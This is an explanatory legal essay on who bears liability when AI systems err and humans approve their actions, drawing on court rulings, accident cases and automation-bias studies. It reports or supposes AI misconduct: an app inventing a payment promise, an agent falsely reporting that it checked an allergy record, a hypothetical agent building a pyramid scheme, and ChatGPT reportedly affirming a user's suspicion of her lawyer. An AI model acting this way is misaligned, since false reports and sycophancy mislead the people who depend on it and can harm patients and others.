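In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions, and it gave the wrong address for a campus. It then repeated the error and generated a promise to pay ¥100,000 (about $14,000) if the answer was wrong, along with an invitation to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

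The court classified generative AI as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show that the company was at fault, and a wrong answer alone was not enough. The company had clearly warned users and taken common measures to improve accuracy, such as having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers. The court also found no proof that the wrong address had caused the user a real loss. Liang describes the Chinese approach as strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

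The promise did not bind the company either, because an AI is not a legal subject and can't act as the company's agent or representative. This seems sensible, since hardly anyone would believe that a company had staked ¥100,000 on a campus address. The ruling is harder to reconcile with *Moffatt*, in which the tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. But Air Canada set its own refund policy, so customers could expect its website to describe it correctly, while the Chinese company had no special knowledge of the university.

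### The Munich ruling

The Munich court was much less persuaded by the argument that users should check. On January 20, 2026, a Google search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview saying that the publisher was known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. None of the cited sources made that link, and the first did not mention the publisher. The publishers' lawyer complained on February 2, but a similar summary still appeared on February 10, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

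Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the attached links. The court applied a doctrine from German press law that people who read only the front page may take a self-contained statement at face value. The publisher can't escape liability by arguing that further research would have disproved it. The summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to look further. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

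The court also thought that Google could have checked the summary, since comparing it with its sources didn't require contacting anyone. It did not decide whether Google would have to do this before receiving a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. The publishers lost on two of the statements they objected to, and Google had to pay 80 percent of the court fees. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google's planned appeal could still overturn it.

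### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a state court in Georgia ruled for the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the group's lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling its money.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned of errors, and ChatGPT had first replied that it couldn't open his link. Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint. He worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

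Walters lost on two other grounds. First, he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, as a public figure would have to prove. The judge took into account OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. She rejected the argument that releasing a model that could make false statements was negligent in itself, because that would amount to strict liability. Second, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

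### Why the results differ

| | Hangzhou | Munich | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The user | Businesses that the AI described to the public | A man whom the AI described to one user |
| What the reader knew | The app gave general warnings | The summary gave no sign of a problem | ChatGPT gave general and specific warnings |
| How to check | Look up the campus address | Read several links and find that none supported the claim | Read a document the user already had |
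| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop | Money |
| Result | Company not liable | Google liable | OpenAI not liable |

A warning lets users decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't protect a publisher whose potential customers read that it runs scams. Walters was an outsider too, and no one had warned him. His case was weaker because only one person had read the false statement, and that person hadn't believed it.

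The remedy probably mattered as well. A German court can order a company to stop making a harmful statement without finding that it was careless. Walters and the Hangzhou user sought damages and had to prove fault, which made the companies' warnings and other precautions relevant. The Munich judges might have paid more attention to Google's precautions if the publishers had sued for lost sales.

Neither ruling in favor of a developer involved someone who suffered a serious loss after believing a plausible answer. Riehl had strong reasons to doubt what he read and the means to check it. In the other case, the campus address was fairly easy to find, and the program's offer of ¥100,000 was a good reason to distrust it. A ruling that a general notice excuses a developer when its agent falsely reports a medical check would go considerably further than either of these.

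The Munich court's point about usefulness applies especially to AI agents. An AI that drafts a legal brief can save a lawyer several days, even if reading the cited cases then takes an afternoon. But an agent's allergy check saves a clinician no time if they have to open every record anyway. Opening the records for 60 renewals, at two minutes each, would take two hours. A vendor that sells the check as a time-saver can't easily argue that users should have repeated it. This doesn't excuse a clinician who ignores a specific sign that something is wrong, and users may still need to check a sample of the agent's work.

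### Terms of service

Developers also put the duty to check into their contracts. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They should not treat output as their only source of factual information. The same terms limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

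Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, users acknowledge that actions may contain errors and that they should not rely on output or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Taken literally, the terms allow little unattended use of an agent. Users can read a proposed action before approving it, but they often can't tell whether the agent carried it out correctly until afterwards, when it may be too late to reverse it.

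Such terms help a developer most in a dispute with its own customer. In *Walters*, they helped show what Riehl knew about the risk of error. They don't bind the patient in the prescription case, and may not bind the clinician either if the hospital signed the contract. In the UK, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

A company's advertising can also undermine its terms. If a developer sells an agent to hospitals as trustworthy and reliable, the kind of claim that the eight states suing OpenAI object to, it will struggle to argue that a clinician should have known not to believe the agent's report.

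## Are the people who approve blamed for failures they could not prevent?

A duty to verify makes sense only if the user had a real chance of catching the error. Critics argue that companies often ask a person to check an automated system without giving them the information, time or power to do it well, and that this person gets blamed when the system fails. The best-known version of this criticism predates today's AI agents and comes from research on nuclear and aviation accidents.

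### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a person blamed in this way protects the technology's reputation. Companies may plan this, but it can also happen by accident, since the operator is usually the person closest to the failure.

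One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close, so more cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

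That was a serious mistake, but the operators made it because their instruments gave them wrong information. They had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator and had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Nothing in the control room showed that workers had left some valves closed after a test two days earlier. Managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the plant running. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error. A presidential commission described the wider problems, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

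Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the crew. A junior pilot raised the nose instead of lowering it, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had begun replacing these sensors because of the icing problem, but this plane still had the old ones.

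In both cases Elish finds a mismatch between control and blame. Automation did most of the flying, so the younger Air France pilots had little practice flying by hand. But US aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

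Two accidents are too few to show how common this is, and Elish also describes a case where the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians who operated it. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. Elish thinks the press blamed the computer partly because the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and partly because investigators had months to trace the fault before the accidents became public.

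Like the clinician in the prescription case, the technicians acted on a machine's false report about what it had done, but the clinician could have checked. Who gets blamed for the patient's reaction may therefore depend on how soon someone looks at the hospital's access log. Until then, the clinician's approval is the clearest evidence.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash, and within days the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then found that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking while its own software was driving, and Elish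 reports that the braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin, 2026) reports that the driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and in 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offense of endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

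Htin, a lawyer who specializes in AI governance, calls the driver a "liability sponge". People who watch a system that nearly always works lose concentration, so Uber should have expected a distracted driver. That is a good argument against Uber but only a partial excuse for the driver, whose job was to watch the road and who could have looked up. Still, the outcome fits Elish's theory fairly well, because Uber paid money but the only criminal conviction was of the driver, who had no influence over the software.

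### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami divided the blame more evenly. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

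In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

The claimants argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The jury also considered how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That description is close to Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, though Tesla meant it as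 praise for the car. The footage later turned out to be staged. Elish also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal in which the car would decide to change lanes and the driver would approve with the turn signal, much like the clinician's arrangement.

Tesla's supporters think the jury put too little blame on the driver. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), four business groups argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. They say no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a manufacturer needn't warn people of the obvious danger of not looking at the road. They also point out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for no reason and cause a different crash.

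The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also argues against the punitive damages, stressing that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

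If the verdict survives, it will show that a jury can also blame the manufacturer, even when the driver behaved recklessly. But reaching that verdict took six years and a good deal of internal evidence. The judge had sanctioned Tesla after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Without that kind of evidence, a jury might assign nearly all of the fault to the driver.

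The clinician has a better excuse than McGee, who knew he wasn't looking at the road and had at most a general belief that the car would cope. The clinician had read a specific statement that the agent had checked this patient's record.

### Automation bias

Several trials have found automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that worries the FDA, in doctors, including some who had learned about the risk. The bias can therefore help excuse a professional, which it would hardly do if it affected only careless or untrained people.

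One was a randomized trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions along with their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

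The doctors who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed suggestions also reduced how often the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right, from 90.5 to 76.1 percent of cases. These averages include the three cases without errors, so the effect on the three with errors was presumably larger. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70 percent of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

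An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
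|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These radiologists had the evidence on the screen in front of them. But the researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than most hospitals would tolerate, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make this mistake in practice.

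Other results are weaker. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9 percent of cases when they saw its suggestion and in 40.4 percent when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and doctors often made the same mistakes on their own. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgment.

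*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence from real clinics. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't, and found no systematic difference. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's reports wholesale, but we can't tell from similar notes what they would have done with a false report.

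Among people outside medicine, *automation bias* seems to depend on who is checking the AI and how much effort a correction takes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9 percent of a sample of the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9 percent of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets' training may explain the gap, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

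Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that showing them its reasons sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers. The ordering agent's message might therefore have been even more misleading if it had described the allergy check in detail.

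### Losing attention when errors are rare

Someone who monitors a reliable system for a long time also becomes worse at noticing when it fails, which psychologists call *vigilance decrement*. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. The system that controls engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots, who were used to it working, did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not regain control of the plane.

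A more accurate agent makes this problem worse. At the invented rate of one false report in every 5,000 orders, a clinician who approves 60 orders a day would meet one about every 83 working days. Most of those would do no harm, because few patients are allergic to the drug they take. After a year, nearly all of the clinician's experience would suggest that opening the record is a waste of time.

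This clinician may not be biased. The mammogram readers overlooked contrary evidence they could see, but here the allergy was in a record the clinician hadn't opened. Believing a source that is right 4,999 times out of 5,000 is usually sensible, and people do it with laboratory results every day. The trials therefore support the clinician only indirectly, by showing that even trained people are an unreliable safeguard. That is mainly an argument against hospitals that rely on approval alone.

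### Whom people blame

Elish drew her conclusions from news reports and official inquiries. Experiments can test more directly whether people blame the human or the machine, and the results depend on what each did.

Awad and colleagues asked almost 5,000 people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a computer drive together. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* explains. If jurors regard approving an order without opening the allergy record as a mistake, then both the clinician and the AI have made one, and the clinician could get the larger share of the blame.

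*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants because of discrimination. The story did not indicate which member was responsible. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. This happened even when participants had to imagine being that human.

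The researchers think people see an AI as a constrained tool that follows its instructions, so only the human seems able to have decided otherwise. In their data, this view of the AI's autonomy explained the effect better than beliefs about whether it has a mind. They did not register their plans in advance, and all the stories involved a bank. The stories were also deliberately unclear about who had gone wrong, whereas an access log could show that the ordering agent never opened the record.

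In other experiments, automation reduced the blame on humans. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm caused by ordinary cars and human soldiers with the same harm caused by self-driving cars and robot soldiers. People blamed the user of a self-driving car less than the driver of an ordinary one. When the humans were less involved, or didn't know about the programming that led to the harm, people shifted the blame to others.

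The two sets of results are compatible. People seem to be blamed less for leaving a task to a machine than for doing it badly themselves, but they are blamed more for sharing a task with a machine than for sharing it with another person. Approving an agent's work falls between sharing a task and handing it over. A clinician who reads and approves each order looks like a partner in the decision, even though the agent did nearly all the work.

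Blame also depends on whether the AI was right. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality on a scan if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. This suggests that jurors treat agreement with an AI as a partial excuse, which would help the clinician, who did what the agent's report seemed to justify. But Nguyen and colleagues, who also used mock jurors, found that some of the AI's share of the blame may shift to the user when jurors are told that an AI can't legally bear fault.

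Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article that draws on the work of McManus and others, argue that blaming an AI can be useful. They agree that an AI can't be responsible for anything. But they think the complaints people make about it indicate where to investigate:

- Complaints that nobody understands the system point to a lack of transparency.
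- Complaints that nobody could overrule it suggest that it has taken too much authority away from people.
- Moral outrage at the result suggests that the system has crossed a line people care about.

They present no new data, and a complaint can be mistaken. But the clinician would probably complain that the agent said it had checked, and that complaint would lead an investigator straight to the access log.

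Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. It alleges that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny elderly patients care that their doctors had approved, knowing that the tool was wrong 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the allegations are true, those reviewers are in danger of becoming a crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent. If the company is right, the reviewers had real control and it is fair to ask them to explain their decisions. A court can't tell which account is correct just from the presence of a human reviewer.

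### Objections to the critique

Elish writes that her article is about cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability, which limits what it can prove about lawsuits. Injured people usually sue whoever can pay, so companies often pay for their staff's mistakes. The Uber victim's family received a settlement from Uber, and Tesla has been ordered to pay far more than its third of the compensation because of punitive damages. If the clinician works for the hospital, the hospital would probably pay the patient.

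The critique is more convincing about criminal charges, professional discipline and dismissal, which fall on individuals and can't be taken over by an employer. Perceptions of fault can also affect compensation indirectly, because Elish suggests that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. The bank experiments give this some support, since participants took on more responsibility themselves when their partner was an AI. A shop owner who feels foolish about approving a deletion may not think to complain to the company whose agent misled them.

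Another objection is that many users could easily have prevented the harm. McGee only needed to look up. The lawyers who filed invented cases could have searched for them, and the clinician could have opened the record in two minutes. Elish's definition requires that the person had limited control, so it doesn't cover everyone who takes the blame for an automated system. Applying it too widely would also be unfair to the people these users hurt.

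Removing the user's fault could also make users less careful. A clinician who could never be at fault for an approval would have less reason to read the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which suggests that responsibility can improve attention. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a clinician to open a record, but a clinician without two hours to spare still can't open 60 of them, and an owner without technical knowledge still can't interpret a command.

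### Laws that require a human in the loop

Legal scholars have replied to some of these objections by asking why the human is there. In their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II define a human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This definition covers the clinician, but also a person who has almost no influence on the result. Crootof and colleagues therefore distinguish between the roles such a person may play, such as catching unusual errors, slowing a decision down or taking responsibility for it.

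In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) builds on this work and argues that companies can use the human as a shield against liability. A company that sells a defective product has long been able to blame the user's carelessness, and adding a human supervisor to every decision gives it many more chances to do so. Contracts can have the same effect by requiring customers to supervise an AI that they don't understand. Tschider objects that people "have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems", which reduces the pressure on developers to fix those systems. She would shift liability towards the people who design, test and manage the AI, whom she calls humans outside the loop.

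This argument is a good answer to the claim that blaming users makes them more careful, because companies need a reason to be careful too. If the hospital and the vendor can always point to the clinician's approval, neither has much reason to pay for software that compares the agent's report with the access log. But the argument doesn't prove that the clinician did nothing wrong, and a court can find both the clinician and the companies at fault.

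Htin worries that governments are making this worse by requiring human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, and a California bill would require a human to approve an AI's actions in critical infrastructure. If a law requires constant attention that people can't sustain, even a conscientious person will eventually break it. Htin describes this as, in effect, mandating a breach of duty.

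To make the point, Htin uses a well-known formula for negligence, named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to find tumors from patterns too subtle for a human to see, and asks a doctor to confirm each result. No amount of effort would let the doctor confirm them, so the burden of precaution (B) is in effect infinite and the doctor can't be negligent for missing an error. Yet after a patient is harmed, a court may decide with hindsight that someone should have noticed.

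That is right about tumors that no human can see, but much less so about the prescription case, where the burden is only two minutes. Htin is also a little unfair to the AI Act, which mentions automation bias and requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what this should mean in practice. Overseers should know that they may overrule the system, practice on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its limits when they make a decision. Overruling it should not hurt their careers, for instance by lowering their measured output.

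Where a law requires oversight and the deployer doesn't provide these conditions, the breach should count against the deployer first. Htin similarly argues that a deployer should be considered negligent if it puts a human in the loop without designing the work around what people can do. One of his suggestions is to make the human commit to a view before seeing the AI's. In the hospital, the ordering screen could ask the clinician to enter the patient's allergies before it displayed the agent's report. This would probably have prevented the reaction, but it would also have taken up the two minutes that the agent was meant to save.

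### Which tasks favor which argument

The critique and the duty to verify each apply to some tasks. Which one applies seems to depend mostly on whether the user could see evidence other than the AI's own statement, had time to look at it, had the training to understand it, and could refuse without being punished.

| Task | Evidence | Time | Training | Freedom to refuse | Stronger argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
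| A lawyer files a brief that an AI drafted | Published cases | Usually days | Yes | Yes | Duty to verify |
| A clinician approves one renewal on a quiet day | The allergy record | Two minutes is affordable | Yes | Yes | Duty to verify, weakened by the false report |
| A clinician must approve 60 renewals before lunch | The allergy record | Far too little | Yes | Only in theory | The critique |
| A shop owner approves deleting files that an agent calls duplicates | The files, which are hard to compare | Enough | No | Yes | Mostly the critique |
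| A doctor confirms a tumor that only an AI can detect | None | Makes no difference | Doesn't help | Perhaps | The critique |

Nothing stops lawyers from checking the AI's work, so the sanctions rulings against them are mostly fair. The shop owner, by contrast, was free to refuse but had no good way of telling whether they should. If the agent had offered to make a backup first and the owner had declined, the owner's duty to verify would be much stronger.

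The clinician's blame is harder to judge, because two of the four conditions depend on the hospital. The hospital decides how many approvals a clinician must handle and whether someone who stops to open records will get into trouble for being slow. If it expected 60 renewals before lunch, it made the full check impossible and should not blame the clinician for skipping it. On a quiet day the clinician has less of an excuse, because they could have spent two minutes checking a better source than the agent's message.

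Even then, a reasonable clinician might not check every record. On the invented figures used earlier, opening every record would cost ten times what it saved, so skipping the check is not negligent under Hand's formula. A much higher error rate would reverse that result, and so could warning signs such as a drug that often causes severe reactions or an earlier false report that the clinician had noticed.

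The clinician can't do this calculation because they don't know the error rate. The hospital could work out the rate by comparing the agent's reports with its access logs, and the developer could estimate it through testing. A hospital that has never checked the rate, or that knows it and hasn't told its staff, has a weak argument that the clinician should have known when to check.

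## Who answers to a third party harmed by an approved action?

A person who harms someone can't escape liability just by showing that somebody else misled them. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the misled person was careless and considers the false statement as part of the evidence. Courts face a similar problem when a driver stops in traffic and waves another driver through a turn. If the turning driver hits a motorcyclist in the next lane, American courts generally ask whether a careful driver would have looked as well. The wave may help the turning driver's defense, but it rarely decides the case, and in many states the driver who waved can be liable too.

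The clinician in the prescription case is in much the same position. If a court decides that a reasonable clinician would have trusted the allergy report, the clinician owes the patient nothing. Otherwise the clinician is liable, and the patient can also sue the hospital and the developer for their own carelessness, separately from any claim under section 311.

Some wrongs don't depend on carelessness. Suppose a customer leaves a painting at the shop for framing, the shop owner's agent wrongly reports that it belongs to the shop, and the owner approves its sale. The owner is liable to the customer for *conversion*, which means dealing with someone else's property as if it were one's own. An honest mistake is generally no defense, even if the owner had good reason to believe the agent.

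### The innocent agent

In criminal law, an *innocent agent* is someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person, and the law treats that other person as the criminal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife had committed no crime.

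A mistaken belief can have the same effect. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975), a husband led a friend to believe that his wife consented to sex with the friend, when she did not. The Court of Appeal upheld the husband's conviction but quashed the friend's, because the jury had found that the friend believed him, although without good reason. (English law now requires such a belief to be reasonable.)

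Like Saunders's wife, the clinician unknowingly passed on a danger. But she was innocent because her husband was guilty of using her, and in the prescription case nobody is guilty of using the clinician. Krook describes the same difficulty in a hypothetical case where a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme, using people it hired online. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the AI can't have a guilty mind. The hired people are guilty only if they knew what they were part of, so nobody may be guilty.

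This gap is narrower than it looks, because some crimes require only extreme carelessness. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the manslaughter conviction of an anesthetist who had failed to notice for several minutes that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. If the allergic patient had died in England, prosecutors could have considered the same charge against the clinician. The clinician would then have a good argument that the carelessness was not gross, because the agent's report gave reassurance that the anesthetist did not have.

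The rule also doesn't protect people who understand what they are doing. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was caught on royal grounds with a crossbow after a chatbot praised his plan to kill the Queen. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime, but Chail was still responsible.

The innocent agent is only an analogy when it comes to compensation. It supports shifting responsibility towards whoever caused the mistake, but a civil court can order a company to pay without finding deliberate wrongdoing. It can also order the clinician to pay for an honest mistake that a careful person would not have made.

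### Whether the approval breaks the chain

The developer's main defense against the patient would be that the clinician's approval was a *superseding cause*, a later act that the law treats as breaking the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. This defense goes further than arguing that the clinician was partly at fault, because a developer that succeeds with it owes the patient nothing, however carelessly it built the agent.

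The patient must first show that the developer's conduct contributed to the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that many claims against chatbot companies will depend on causation, and notes that the test in California is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The allergy report easily meets this test because it was the clinician's reason for approving the order.

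The court then asks whether the later act was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another person's negligence does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have realized that someone might act that way, or if a reasonable person would not consider the act highly extraordinary. The defendant doesn't have to foresee the exact sequence of events. If the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that later act, the act can't release the defendant, even if it was a crime.

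*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), from New York's highest court, is the usual illustration. A contractor had put too little protection around a hole it was digging in a street. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication had a seizure and drove into the site, and hot liquid enamel badly burned a worker. The contractor blamed the driver. The court held that a jury could still find the contractor liable, because a car entering the site was exactly the danger that proper barriers would have prevented.

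A clinician's failure to check is a similar kind of danger. False reports about the allergy record need to be prevented because some clinicians are likely not to open it. If they always did, a false report would do no harm. A developer also sells an agent so that people can act on what it tells them. The trials on automation bias help the patient's case as well as the clinician's, because they make it very hard to argue that nobody could have predicted a misplaced approval.

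The developer could reply that it told users to verify the agent's work and expected them to comply. That might reduce its share of the fault, but the warning is also evidence that the developer knew users had a habit of not checking.

A manufacturer can still escape liability if the person between it and the victim knew about the specific danger. In *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances* (1962), a fireman handed a nurse some chemical heating blocks for a child who had nearly drowned. The nurse put them directly against the child's skin, and they burned the child. The fireman had learned in training that the blocks had to be wrapped first. New York's highest court held that if he knew this and said nothing, his silence could release the manufacturer from liability, even if its label was inadequate. Similarly, if a clinician remembered the patient's allergy and approved the order anyway, the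 developer would probably not be liable.

The hospital's conduct could also break the chain of causation. Suppose the developer had told the hospital that the agent was inventing allergy checks and had offered a free update that stopped it, but the hospital did nothing for eight months. A court might decide that responsibility for preventing the harm had by then passed to the hospital. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not be nearly enough to shift that responsibility.

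Courts are more willing to find a superseding cause when the later act is a deliberate crime, and two pending cases against OpenAI raise that issue. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. Adams had never used ChatGPT, and her estate stresses in its complaint that she couldn't protect herself "from a danger she could not see" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). A federal judge let the case continue in April 2026 but left open whether ChatGPT had caused her death, according to Courthouse News.

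In the other case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if OpenAI wins, the ruling would have little bearing on the clinician, because a busy person approving a plausible request is much easier to foresee than a mass shooting.

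### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The closest case so far to a lawsuit by the patient against the developer was brought by an insurer. On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over legal bills that it says a ChatGPT user caused. The facts that follow are the insurer's allegations.

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had bought disability insurance for its staff from Nippon Life. In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, then decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon Life made a payment, and Dela Torre gave up all claims about her policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again.

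On January 3, 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied on January 7 that there had been no errors and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT told her that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

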